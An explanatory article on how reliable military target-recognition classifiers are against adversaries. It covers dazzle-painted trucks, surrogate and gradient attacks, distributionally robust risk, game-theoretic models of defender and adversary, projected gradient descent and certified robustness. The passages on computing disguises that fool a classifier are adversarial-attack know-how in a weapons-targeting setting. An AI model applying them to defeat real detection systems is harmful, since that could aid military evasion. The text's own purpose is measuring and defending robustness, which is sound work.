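Humphreys expects each paint scheme to work only briefly. The defender would need to retrain on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, after which the trucks could get a new pattern and the cycle would start again. A report by The Economist, carried in Spanish by Infobae, similarly predicts that zebra trucks will turn up in the training data once they are common enough. The stripes might then help the classifier identify military trucks, because civilian trucks don't usually have them.

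A Russian truck has since appeared in a swirling black-and-white design, so the cycle may already have started. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that promotes military technology, told RFE/RL that Russian forces are "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine is adapting too. He told The Economist that Ukraine is adapting faster. If the Russians compare which trucks survive, they are improving the paint by trial and error. Learning this way would be slow and noisy, because a truck can survive for many reasons unrelated to its paint.

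Neither side has published a measurement of the paint's effect. Brave1 declined to discuss specifics, and neither news report gives a detection rate for painted or unpainted trucks. A basic test would film the same truck with and without stripes, at the same ranges and angles, and compare recall at a fixed threshold. Anyone interpreting the result would also have to consider the human operator, because people still fly most attack drones and the stripes are unlikely to fool them. Brave1 also says that a human authorizes every strike. For now, the paint matters mainly where software selects what the operator looks at or guides the final dive.

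### Letting a program search for the disguise

An adversary can also use a program to search for a disguise. Without access to the real model, it can train a surrogate model as a stand-in and compute a disguise that defeats the surrogate. It then relies on transfer, meaning that the disguise also works against the real model. The disguise can be much less effective there. The TNO patterns lost more than half of their effect on a detector for another kind of imagery, though the difference in imagery may account for part of that loss.

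When the program has access to the real model, it can follow that model's gradient. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) attacked an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network in this way, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. The network's accuracy fell from 94.38% to 1.25%.

Which of these steps an adversary can take depends largely on what it knows about the classifier. The evidence for the last two steps comes from laboratory tests, usually run under far more controlled conditions than a battlefield offers. DARPA's *SABER*, a program to build a team that attacks the Pentagon's own AI systems, is based on the premise that nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. DARPA concludes that the risks remain largely unknown, which is a reason to test, not evidence that they are small.

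### A scale from the average case to the worst case

All of these steps change the distribution of inputs, so one formula can cover them. Call the tested distribution P₀. For any number r, consider every distribution P within distance r of P₀, and take the one on which the classifier does worst:

risk(r) = max E[loss(x)], where x is drawn from P, over all P with W(P, P₀) ≤ r

This is called distributionally robust risk. W is the Wasserstein distance. If two distributions are piles of earth, it is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels.

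At r = 0, the only distribution allowed is P₀, so the formula gives the average risk. Raising r only adds distributions, so the risk can't fall. When r is very large, every input can move to the worst place it can reach, and the formula gives the worst case. The costs determine which places an input can reach. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, put an infinite cost on changing the true label, so a disguised tank still counts as a tank. They note that an infinite cost can also confine changes to one region of the image, which might be the vehicle.

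Suppose a classifier gets 1% of images wrong. Another 9% lie at distance 0.5 from their nearest error, 40% at distance 1 and 50% at distance 4. The adversary's budget r is the average distance it may move an image, and it causes the most errors by moving the images closest to an error first.

| Budget r | How the adversary spends it | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing to spend | 1% |
| 0.045 | Moves the 9% by 0.5 each | 10% |
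| 0.2 | Also moves another 15.5% by 1 each | 25.5% |
| 0.445 | Moves all of the 40% by 1 each | 50% |
| 2.445 | Also moves the last 50% by 4 each | 100% |

Adversarial risk, as defined earlier, instead caps the change to each image separately. With a cap of 1, the adversary can make the classifier wrong on 50% of these images, including those it already misclassified. With an average budget of 1, the adversary can change the easily fooled images by less than 1 and some of the others by more, which raises the risk to about 64%. The risk under an average budget is never lower than under a cap of the same size, because an adversary that changes every image by at most r also changes them by at most r on average.

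Searching over all possible distributions looks infeasible, so Sinha and colleagues use a theorem that replaces the search with a separate calculation for each image. In this calculation, a penalty of γ for each unit of change replaces the adversary's budget. For each image, the adversary looks for the change that maximizes the loss minus the total penalty. For any γ, the average of these maximum values plus γ times r is an upper limit on risk(r), and the γ that gives the lowest limit makes it equal to risk(r).

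In the example with r = 0.2, set the penalty to 1 per unit of distance. The 1% of images already wrong each contribute a loss of 1, and the 9% at distance 0.5 each contribute 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The rest contribute 0, because the penalty for changing them would be at least as large as the loss gained. The average is 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.055, and adding the penalty times r, 1 × 0.2, gives 0.255, the 25.5% in the table.

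Sinha and colleagues used this to train networks and to compute guaranteed limits on the risk. Training took five to ten times as long as the ordinary method. The guarantees require a network whose output varies smoothly with its input, and the method is efficient only for small to moderate r. Their experiments tested changes too faint to see, which are much smaller than the change made by a new coat of paint.

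Some measures of the difference between distributions work well only when the set of possible inputs stays fixed and just their frequencies change, as in a move from mostly desert to mostly forest when the tests included both. A Wasserstein distance also allows for inputs that never appeared in the tests, such as a striped truck.

Nobody has measured r for the cases above, and r alone would not put them in order. It describes how far the inputs move, while the steps in the first table describe how well that movement is aimed at causing errors. Changing from an oblique to an overhead view alters nearly every pixel, so it moves the inputs a long way, but not in the most harmful direction. For a given r, a natural change produces one of the allowed distributions, and the formula gives the worst of them, which an optimizing adversary tries to reach.

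### Measures in between

Some researchers consider the average case too lenient and the worst case too strict, and have looked for a standard between them. In 2021, Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, suggested one that works like a dial. Take random changes to an image, raise the loss on each to the power q, average the results, and take the q-th root:

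(E[loss^q])^(1/q)

At q = 1, this measure is the average loss over random changes. As q increases, it gives more weight to the largest losses, and in the limit it equals the maximum loss. Suppose 1% of changes cause a loss of 1 and the rest cause none. The measure is then 0.01 at q = 1, 0.63 at q = 10 and 0.955 at q = 100.

Rice and colleagues computed this for three CIFAR-10 networks, allowing changes of up to 0.03 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Lower values are better.

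| How the network was trained | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Randomly changed images | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Attacked images | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The network trained on attacked images performs worst in the first column and best from q = 100 onwards. A buyer who compared the three networks on random changes would choose one that performs ten times worse under attack.

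The loss at high values of q is hard to estimate because random draws seldom hit the changes that cause a high loss. With 500 random draws, the estimate for the ordinary network at q = 1,000 was 1.216. Rice and colleagues got 4.991 by drawing changes in a sequence that increasingly favored those with a high loss. Even that was far below the loss a gradient attack could cause.

Robey and colleagues objected that a value of q has no clear meaning for the user. They proposed probabilistic robustness, which allows up to a share ρ of random changes to cause an error. At ρ = 1%, the classifier must withstand at least 99% of random changes to an image. To train for this, they minimized the average loss over the worst few random changes, a quantity borrowed from financial risk management.

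On CIFAR-10, their network passed the 1% test on 88.55% of images, compared with 82.90% for the best adversarially trained network. It also kept nearly all of its ordinary accuracy, at 93.82%. But under a gradient attack it classified only 0.71% of images correctly, slightly fewer than the ordinary network, while the same adversarially trained network classified 50.02% correctly.

High-dimensional geometry explains how this is possible. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat, and random changes are spread evenly through a ball of radius ε in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. The image passes the 1% test if the boundary is more than about 0.04ε away. An adversary who knows the direction to the boundary may therefore need a change only one twenty-fourth as long as those in the test. Guaranteeing a distance of even half of ε would require lowering the tolerance from 1% to less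 than 1 in 10¹⁹⁰, which is too small to check by sampling.

Robey and colleagues proved a related result for two classes with bell-curve distributions and a flat boundary. As the number of dimensions grows, the accuracy lost by being probabilistically robust shrinks towards zero at any tolerance above zero, but not at zero tolerance. They present this as an advantage, but against an adversary it means that the requirement barely reduces accuracy because it asks almost nothing of the classifier.

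*On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) describes the kind of opponent such measures suit. It says the usual worst-case adversary may be "too strong and unnatural", and replaces it with a "lazy adversary" that fixes a set of changes and their probabilities, then picks among them at random. That is a fair model of dust, or of crews who put up nets in a hurry, but not of an opponent who repaints trucks after seeing which ones the drones hit.

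### Whether natural robustness predicts adversarial robustness

If classifiers that cope well with ordinary variation also resisted attack, testers could use random tests instead of adversarial ones, which take more work. For small pixel changes, the evidence is mostly against this. On MNIST, the probabilistically robust network of Robey and colleagues and an adversarially trained network scored almost the same on the random 1% test, passing on 98.54% and 98.34% of images. Under a gradient attack, the first classified 26.03% of images correctly and the second 94.45%.

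The largest comparison, *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It evaluated 229 networks on seven image datasets, covering 13 training methods. Training against worst-case changes usually improved robustness to random changes as well, with little or no extra computation. Training for random changes did not give comparable resistance to attack, but it gave higher accuracy on unaltered images and a smaller gap between training and test results, so a defender who expects no opponent has good reason to prefer it.

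Robustness carries over in one direction, from adversarial changes to small natural ones, because a uniform shift of every input is one of the changes an adversary with the same limit could have made. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) therefore treats adversarial risk as an upper limit on the risk from shifts in the mean of the inputs. This holds only for shifts within the adversary's limit. A change of season or sensor alters an image by far more than a limit such as 8/255 per pixel, so resistance to attacks that small does not guarantee accuracy on images with snow.

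Natural robustness may be more informative when the adversary can vary only a few things. Rice and colleagues also tested small rotations, flips, crops and changes of size on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For the ordinary network, 500 random draws came much closer to the worst case than they had for pixel changes. The loss at q = 1,000 was 3.865, against a worst loss found of 5.625, whereas for pixel changes it was 1.216 against 18.142. Training on random rotations and crops cut the worst loss found to 2.021.

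The difference is the number of dimensions. A few hundred samples can cover the combinations of a handful of settings, but almost none of the possible changes to 3,072 pixel values. An adversary who can only choose where a launcher is parked, which way it faces and when it moves is closer to having a handful of settings. Testing at many angles, sites and times of day would reveal a good deal about how a classifier performs against that adversary, provided that testers report the worst combination as well as the average. It would reveal much less about performance against an adversary who can paint the launcher, because paint offers far more possibilities than a test could sample. For the same reason, trial and error works better for an adversary with few choices, and a computed pattern is much more valuable to one with many.

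None of these experiments tested the effects of seasons, terrain or real sensors, and none used military imagery. It remains an open question whether a target recognition classifier that stays accurate from summer to winter is also more reliable against a painted truck.

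## Reliability as the value of a game between classifier and adversary

The measures described so far hold the classifier fixed and vary its inputs. In a war, the defender also chooses which classifier to field, sets the decision threshold, and can switch classifiers when the adversary changes its disguises. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides, accounts for both sides' choices. It also gives a definition of reliability that suits an adversary who adapts: the failure rate when each side plays as well as it can.

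### Players, options and payoffs

A game has players, a list of options for each, called strategies, and a payoff for every combination of strategies. The defender's strategies are the classifiers it could field, with each threshold setting counted as a separate classifier. The adversary's strategies are what it can do to its vehicles, such as leaving them plain, painting them, or covering them with a screen that hides their heat. The payoff M(c, a) is the miss rate, the chance that classifier c raises no alarm on a target treated with action a. The adversary wants a high miss rate and the defender wants a low one. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the game is zero-sum.

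The defender must limit false alarms as well as misses, because a classifier that flags everything never misses. Farokhi (2019), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification*, maximizes the share of targets detected while capping the share of other objects flagged at a fixed level. The adversary in this model can alter only its own objects, so it can't affect false alarms, though a real adversary can influence them by building decoys.

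Disguises also have drawbacks for the adversary. A tank under three meters of earth is hard to detect, but it can't fight. Farokhi limited the average squared size of the changes. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) instead subtracts a penalty for each change from the adversary's gain, so the adversary alters an object only when the gain from fooling the classifier exceeds the penalty.

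The worst-case failure rate of classifier c is the largest M(c, a) over all actions a available to the adversary. It is therefore defined only for a given classifier and a given set of actions.

### An invented example

Suppose a drone can carry only one camera. Classifier A uses a visible-light camera and classifier B uses an infrared one, and testers have set both to the same false alarm rate. The adversary can paint a vehicle or drape a heat screen over it, but not both, because the screen would cover the paint. The numbers in this example are invented.

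| Target | Miss rate of A | Miss rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2% | 4% |
| Painted | 70% | 6% |
| Heat-screened | 8% | 60% |

A does better than B on a test of randomly chosen plain vehicles, and it would still do better if the test included a few disguised ones. If 5% of the test vehicles were painted and 5% were heat-screened, A would miss 5.7% overall and B 6.9%.

Which classifier is better against an adversary depends on the disguises the adversary can use. The last row of the next table uses a mixture of the two classifiers, which the following paragraphs explain.

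| Disguises the adversary can use | Defender's best choice | Highest miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | 2% |
| Paint | B | 6% |
| Heat screens | A | 8% |
| Paint or heat screens | A on 46.6% of flights, B on the rest | 35.8% |

Each row describes the same two classifiers with the same test results. An adversary with only one of the disguises does little damage if the defender has chosen the right camera, but neither camera is safe against an adversary with both.

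### Why the order of moves matters

Suppose the defender puts the infrared camera on every drone. The adversary recovers a crashed drone, finds the camera, and orders heat screens for all its vehicles. This is a best response, meaning the strategy that does best against what the other side is known to be doing. B now misses 60% of the targets. If the defender had chosen A, the adversary would have used paint, and A would have missed 70%. B is therefore the defender's best fixed classifier, with a miss rate of 60%.

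The result is very different if the adversary has to commit first. The defender can then choose B and miss 6% if all the vehicles are painted, or choose A and miss 8% if they are all screened. The adversary's best single commitment is therefore to heat screens, which gives a miss rate of 8%.

The same table gives a miss rate of 60% if the adversary moves last and 8% if the defender does. Moving second is never a disadvantage in a zero-sum game, because the second player can always ignore what it knows about the first player's move. Armed forces usually buy a classifier and use it for months or longer, while a crew can repaint a truck in a day, so the adversary usually moves second and 60% is the relevant number. A defender who can retrain faster than the adversary can repaint its fleet has some of the second player's advantage.

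### Mixed strategies and the minimax theorem

The defender can stop the adversary from responding to its choice by choosing at random. A mixed strategy is a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. Let the defender fit A's camera with probability p and B's with probability 1 − p, and draw again for every flight. The adversary may know p, but must not know the result of the draw. The miss rates are then:

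painted: 70p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 64p

heat-screened: 60(1 − p) + 8p = 60 − 52p

As p rises, painted vehicles escape more often and screened ones less often. The larger of the two rates is lowest when they are equal, at p = 54/116, or about 0.466. Both rates are then about 35.8%, so the adversary does equally well with either disguise. Plain vehicles would escape only 3.1% of the time.

The adversary can do the same calculation. If it paints 44.8% of its vehicles and screens the rest, A and B both miss 35.8%. The value of the game is therefore 35.8%, because the defender can keep the miss rate from going above that and the adversary can keep it from going below, whatever the other does.

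John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game between two players with finitely many strategies has a value. This is the minimax theorem. With p and q as the two sides' probabilities, it can be written

min over p of max over q of E[M] = max over q of min over p of E[M]

where E[M] is the expected miss rate. On the left, the defender announces its probabilities first. On the right, the adversary does. The two are equal, so the order of moves stops mattering once both sides can mix. A pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own is a Nash equilibrium.

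Randomizing cuts the defender's worst-case miss rate from 60% to 35.8%, which is still about 18 times A's 2% miss rate on plain vehicles. The 35.8% is also an average over many flights. A flight with the visible-light camera would detect only about 30% of the vehicles in a column of painted trucks, while a flight with the other camera would detect nearly all of them. Randomizing helps only because A and B fail on different disguises.

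Without an adversary, randomizing among classifiers never beats using the best one, because the mixture's failure rate on a fixed set of inputs is a weighted average of its members' rates. Here the mixture's failure rate on plain vehicles is 1.1 percentage points higher than the best single classifier's.

### When a value exists and how to calculate it

Von Neumann's theorem requires each player to have finitely many strategies, and some games with infinitely many strategies have no value. If two players each name a whole number and the higher one wins, whoever moves second can always win, and randomizing doesn't remove this advantage. An adversary who can change an image has infinitely many options, so it isn't obvious that the classification game has a value.

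In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) proved that the game has a value under fairly mild conditions if both sides can randomize. Their adversary may move each input by up to a fixed distance, and the loss must be bounded and must not jump in certain ways. The defender can then get as close to the value as it likes, and can reach it exactly if it has a finite list of classifiers. Meunier and colleagues also showed that an adversary who already knows the defender's probabilities doesn't need to randomize, because some fixed change to each input does as much damage as any random one. An adversary who has to move first may need to randomize.

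For a finite game, a linear program finds the value. This is a standard type of problem in which a computer minimizes a quantity subject to limits that are all straight-line formulas. In the example, the program looks for the smallest v for which some p between 0 and 1 satisfies

2p + 4(1 − p) ≤ v

70p + 6(1 − p) ≤ v

8p + 60(1 − p) ≤ v

Each line covers one disguise, and v is the miss rate the defender can guarantee. With more classifiers, each has its own probability, and the probabilities must add up to 1. Ordinary software quickly solves programs with thousands of lines.

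Filling in the table is much harder. Each entry is an average-case miss rate, measured on a random sample of vehicles with that disguise. Testers need nearly 400 independent trials to estimate an entry near 50% to within 5 points at 95% confidence, and many frames of one truck are not independent trials. Six entries could therefore take about 2,300 trials. But if every entry is within 5 points of the truth, the calculated value is too.

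### From spam filters to classification games

Much of the early theory came from work on email. Dalvi and colleagues listed aerial surveillance, where targets use increasingly sophisticated camouflage, among the fields with the same problem, but tested their ideas on spam. Their filter scored each word by how much more common it was in spam than in other mail, and blocked a message if the total exceeded a limit. The adversary looked for the easiest set of changes that would bring the total below that limit.

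The test collection held 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered, and all 481 when the adversary could add up to 20 words to each. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounted for these changes. For each message, it added up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the adversary would have turned into that message. The new filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail.

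That recovery is close to a best case, because the new filter was designed with exact knowledge of the adversary's method and costs, while the adversary assumed it still faced the old filter. Each side moved only once in this first round.

Dalvi and colleagues proved that a Nash equilibrium exists for a narrow case, in which every change to a message either costs one unit or is impossible. They left the general case open and instead ran a repeated game in which each side kept responding to the other, and play never settled. Words that the adversary added in one round became suspicious in the next, so the adversary dropped them, and they looked innocent again. Truck camouflage could go through the same cycle, with an old pattern working again after long enough out of use.

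Two later papers treated the order of moves differently. In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, Brückner and Scheffer (2009) had both sides move at once, with interests that conflict but are not exactly opposed, and identified conditions under which there is only one equilibrium. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) had the defender commit to a strategy first and the adversary respond after seeing it. This order of moves, which defines a Stackelberg game, fits a defender whose fielded classifier the adversary can study.

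The leader's problem is hard to solve because evaluating each classifier requires computing the follower's best response to it. Brückner and Scheffer proved that the two nested problems can be reduced to one under three main conditions. The follower's penalty for changing an input must grow with the squared distance it moves that input, its loss must be a smooth, convex function of the classifier's score, and every point in feature space must correspond to some possible input. The third condition is doubtful for vehicles, since most combinations of pixel values don't correspond to anything a crew could build.

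They trained filters on old messages from four collections of real email and tested them on later ones. The best version of their method beat an ordinary support vector machine, a type of classifier, in 69 of the 75 comparisons with a significant difference. The experiment shows that planning for an adversary helps filters handle changes in spam over time, but it doesn't test what happens when a follower studies the leader's actual model, because the senders had never seen any of these filters.

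### Why the defender should randomize its threshold

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) models a defender who can use any classifier and faces either an attacker or an ordinary user, without knowing which. The attacker chooses from a finite list of behaviors, each with a known reward, and incurs a fixed penalty if detected. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and also incurs a penalty for each false alarm on an ordinary user.

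They proved that the defender loses nothing by considering only threshold classifiers, which flag every behavior whose reward to the attacker is above some level. With 20 possible behaviors there are 2²⁰ classifiers, more than a million, but only 21 thresholds. They also gave a procedure that finds every equilibrium of the reduced game. Usually no equilibrium has a single fixed threshold, because the attacker would choose a behavior just below it.

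In equilibrium, the more rewarding of two behaviors the attacker uses must carry a higher chance of detection, by just enough to cancel the extra reward. If it gains the attacker 1 more unit and detection sets the attacker back 4 units, the defender should flag it with a probability 25 percentage points higher. The attacker chooses among the most rewarding behaviors in the same proportions as ordinary users do. For trucks choosing between roads to the front, this would mean using a road twice as often if it carries twice as much civilian traffic, provided both roads are worth using. The defender would always flag trucks on a road the attacker used more than this, while on a road the attacker used less, false alarms would harm the defender more than detections would help.

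Dritsoula and colleagues' game is not zero-sum, because false alarms hurt the defender without benefiting the attacker. But the defender's loss from false alarms depends only on the defender's choice, so adding it to the attacker's payoff wouldn't change which attacks the attacker prefers. The game therefore has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, and a linear program can solve it.

The model assumes that the attacker keeps its reward even when detected, which limits its use for weapons. Dritsoula and colleagues note that this rules out spam filtering, where a blocked message earns nothing. By the same reasoning, their model could describe a launcher that fires before anyone finds it, but not one that a drone destroys on the way to its firing position. They also assume that both sides know all the rewards and costs.

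### Objections to the approach

The most serious objection is that nobody has a full list of the adversary's actions. In the invented example, suppose the adversary learns to paint the heat screens themselves, so that the vehicle fools A as often as paint does and B as often as a screen does. The defender's mixture, which had guaranteed a miss rate of at most 35.8%, now misses 64.7% of these vehicles. The best strategy, using B all the time, still misses 60%. The Marines who hid from a detector under a cardboard box had likewise chosen an action that its developers had not planned for.

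Giving the adversary another action can never lower the value, so a value calculated from an incomplete list of actions is at best a lower bound on the true one. Farokhi made this point about a model in which the adversary could use only linear changes. An incomplete list is still useful if the defender publishes it with the result, as part of the threat model. Someone who thinks of painted screens can then add a row to the table and recalculate the value. An average-case failure rate depends just as much on what the testers thought to include, and it doesn't come with a list of actions to check.

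Another objection is that the two sides' interests aren't exactly opposed. The adversary wants to move supplies and stay alive, and fools the classifier only to do so. Brückner and Scheffer argue that a defender who prepares for the worst case is often too pessimistic. In their spam-filtering tests, the version of their method that assumed exactly opposed interests did worse than the version that modeled the spammers' own interests in 48 of 57 significant comparisons.

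In the example, a defender that knows how much the adversary wants to avoid heavy heat screens can do better than the 35.8% miss rate it could otherwise guarantee, but it can do worse if it is mistaken. Suppose the adversary uses screens only if they raise the miss rate by at least 10 points more than paint does. If the defender announces that it will use A on 38% of flights, painted vehicles escape 30.3% of the time and screened ones 40.2%. The difference is 9.9 points, so the adversary chooses paint. But if the screens are slightly lighter and the adversary needs only a 9-point difference, it uses them, and the miss rate is 40.2%. The zero-sum strategy guarantees 35.8% whatever the adversary's threshold, so it is a reasonable choice where a mistake about the threshold would do serious harm.

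Dalvi and colleagues raised a third objection, that equilibrium strategies assume the opponent plays optimally, which they called highly unrealistic. An equilibrium may well be a poor forecast of what an enemy will do, because armies have habits, shortages and faulty intelligence. Brückner and Scheffer add that when the two sides' interests aren't exactly opposed, a defender who plays an equilibrium strategy can do arbitrarily badly if the adversary doesn't play its part of the same equilibrium. The same can happen if there are several equilibria and each side plays a different one.

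In a zero-sum game, this criticism is much weaker, because the defender isn't relying on a forecast. Its strategy holds the miss rate to 35.8% against any listed action, whether the adversary chose it cleverly or by accident. Dritsoula and colleagues' defender has the same protection, since their game is equivalent to a zero-sum one. But the defender gives up the chance to exploit a mistake. If the adversary only ever uses paint, the mixture still misses 35.8%, while B alone would miss 6%. A defender who notices this can switch to B, but then risks a 60% miss rate if the adversary switches to screens.

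### Bounding the worst case from both sides

Testers cannot try every action an adversary could take against a real classifier, but they can bound its worst-case failure rate. The share of inputs on which an attack search succeeds is a lower bound, because the search can miss errors but every error it finds is real. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no allowed change to a particular input causes an error, so the share of inputs without one is an upper bound.

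Suppose testers take 1,000 images of targets. Their search finds a change that hides the target in 420 of them, and they certify another 300. The worst-case miss rate on these images is between 42% and 70%. The other 280 images are undecided, though a better search or a better method of proof might settle some of them.

The simplest certificate is for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total score is above zero. If the adversary can change each pixel by at most ε, it can lower the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A target whose score is higher than this is safe, meaning that it will still raise the alarm after any such change. For a deep network, one common method calculates the range of values each layer could produce and uses it to calculate the range for the next layer. The ranges get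 wider at each step because they include combinations of values that no single input could produce, so the method fails to certify many images that are safe.

The value of a game has the same two kinds of bound. If the defender in the example chooses A half the time, the worst disguise gives a miss rate of 38%, so the value is at most 38%. If the adversary paints half its vehicles and screens the other half, the defender's best classifier misses 33%, so the value is at least 33%. In a game too large to solve exactly, each side's trial strategy gives a bound, and the gap between the bounds is the most that a better strategy could still gain.

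A mistake about what the adversary can do affects the two bounds on worst-case error differently. If the analysis leaves out some of the adversary's options, the lower bound still holds, because a painted truck that escaped detection in a field trial is a failure whatever else the adversary could have done. The upper bound may not hold, because a certificate covers only the changes in its definition, and one for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel gives no guarantee against paint. If the analysis instead allows changes that the adversary couldn't make, the upper bound remains valid, but the lower bound can be too high because it may count attacks that could never happen.

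## Small bounded perturbations compared with disguises an adversary can build

Attack searches and certificates cover only the changes that researchers allow the adversary to make. In most published research, the adversary may alter the numbers in the image file only slightly, within a fixed limit. Researchers can measure the effect of such changes precisely, and sometimes prove that none of them will cause an error. An army usually can't alter the other side's image files, but it can disguise its own equipment, for example by repainting a truck.

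### The standard threat model

A tester draws an image at random from the test set and gives it to the adversary. The adversary may make any change whose size stays under a limit ε, and wins if the classifier then mislabels the image. Such a change is called a norm-bounded perturbation, because a norm is a mathematical measure of size. Researchers mostly use three norms. The table's examples use CIFAR-10, whose images have 1,024 pixels with three color values each, on a scale from 0 to 1.

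| Norm | What it limits | Example limit | A change that uses up the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | The largest change to any single value | 8/255 | Every value shifts by 8 of the 255 brightness steps |
| ℓ2 | The straight-line distance between the two images | 0.5 | Every value shifts by about 2 steps, or one value shifts by half the full range |
| ℓ1 | The sum of all the changes | 3 | One pixel goes from black to white |

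To search for the worst change under an ℓ∞ limit, a program usually runs projected gradient descent:

1. For each color value, it calculates whether raising or lowering that value would increase the classifier's loss.
2. It moves every value a small, fixed step in that direction.
3. It moves any value that has passed the limit back to the limit. This is the projection.
4. It repeats the first three steps.

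*Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, uses a limit of 8/255, a step of 2/255 and 100 rounds. A value that starts at brightness level 100 can reach 108 in four rounds. A fifth step in the same direction would take it to 110, and the projection would return it to 108. The later rounds still matter because the best direction for one value depends on all the others and can reverse during the attack.

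Adversarial training runs this search during training. For each batch of training images, the program attacks the current network, then adjusts it to classify the attacked images correctly. With ten attack steps, each update takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

### How the best classifiers score under attack

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attack methods. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 defended models on the leaderboard with ordinary networks. The table shows the most robust model in each category.

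| Benchmark and limit | Robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

All four leaders use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adjusts a network after training. The leaderboard has no model newer than 2024. Defenses improve accuracy greatly, since the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Robey and colleagues attacked kept only 1.25% accuracy at 8/255.

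The defended models are less accurate on ordinary images, although part of that gap comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared each defended model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, the average loss in accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across categories. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published an accuracy figure for the exact one.

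Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If the best ordinary ImageNet model gets every attacked image wrong, the most robust model makes fewer errors overall only when attacks make up more than 12.2/(12.2 + 62.12), or about 16%, of the images. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful and assumes the attacks are of the kind the robust model was trained to resist.

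Robust accuracy is also optimistic, because a better attack might succeed where AutoAttack failed. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) noted that three earlier papers had shown 18 proposed defenses to be weaker than first reported. They recommend checking for "hardness inversion", where a defense appears to do better against a more powerful attacker. For example, a classifier should never score higher against an adversary with full knowledge than against one with none, because the first could always ignore what it knows. If it scores higher, the attack probably failed to run properly.

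### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right and that have a certificate for the chosen limit. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that accuracy under attack is never below certified accuracy.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) sorts certification methods into relaxation methods, Lipschitz networks, and randomized smoothing. Relaxation methods include the layer-by-layer ranges described earlier. The other two currently do best under an ℓ2 limit.

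A Lipschitz constant K is an upper bound on how much a classifier's score can change per unit of distance the input moves. If the classifier raises an alarm whenever its score is above zero, no change shorter than s/K can stop the alarm for a target with a positive score s. With a score of 2 and a constant of 4, that distance is 0.5.

K is hard to find. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), which covers ten years of this work, multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid upper limit on K, but usually one that is far too high. For ten layers with a constant of 2 each, the limit is 1,024. If the true constant is 4, using 1,024 instead reduces the certified distance from 0.5 to about 0.002. Researchers therefore design networks in which every layer has a constant of 1, which keeps the product at 1.

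Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. The system adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If a share p of the copies would get that answer, and σ is the noise per value, no change shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. This is the earlier formula for the distance to a flat boundary, with p equal to 1 minus the error rate in noise. It is a guarantee here because a flat boundary is the worst case: with any other shape, the vote shifts no faster as the input moves.

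The zero-failure rule applies here because p is estimated from a sample of noisy copies. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, p is at least 99.7% at 95% confidence. With σ = 0.5, the safe distance is then 0.5 × 2.75, or about 1.37. This guarantee is statistical, unlike a Lipschitz certificate, which is exact.

Certified results cover very small changes. In the CIFAR-10 results listed in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), the best earlier method, from 2020, certified 69.8% of images at an ℓ1 limit of 0.5 and 29.2% at a limit of 3. A limit of 3 is enough to repaint one of an image's 1,024 pixels. The paper's own method replaces the network around each image with a straight-line approximation. The paper reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and nearly ten times the speed, but these are the developers' own results.

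Size has been another obstacle. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) say that most Lipschitz models had at most 32 million parameters. They scaled the approach to between 1 and 2 billion, and report certified accuracy on ImageNet up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz models at an ℓ2 distance of 1. That distance is less than the 1.73 needed to turn a single pixel from black to white.

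### Where the standard model departs from the battlefield

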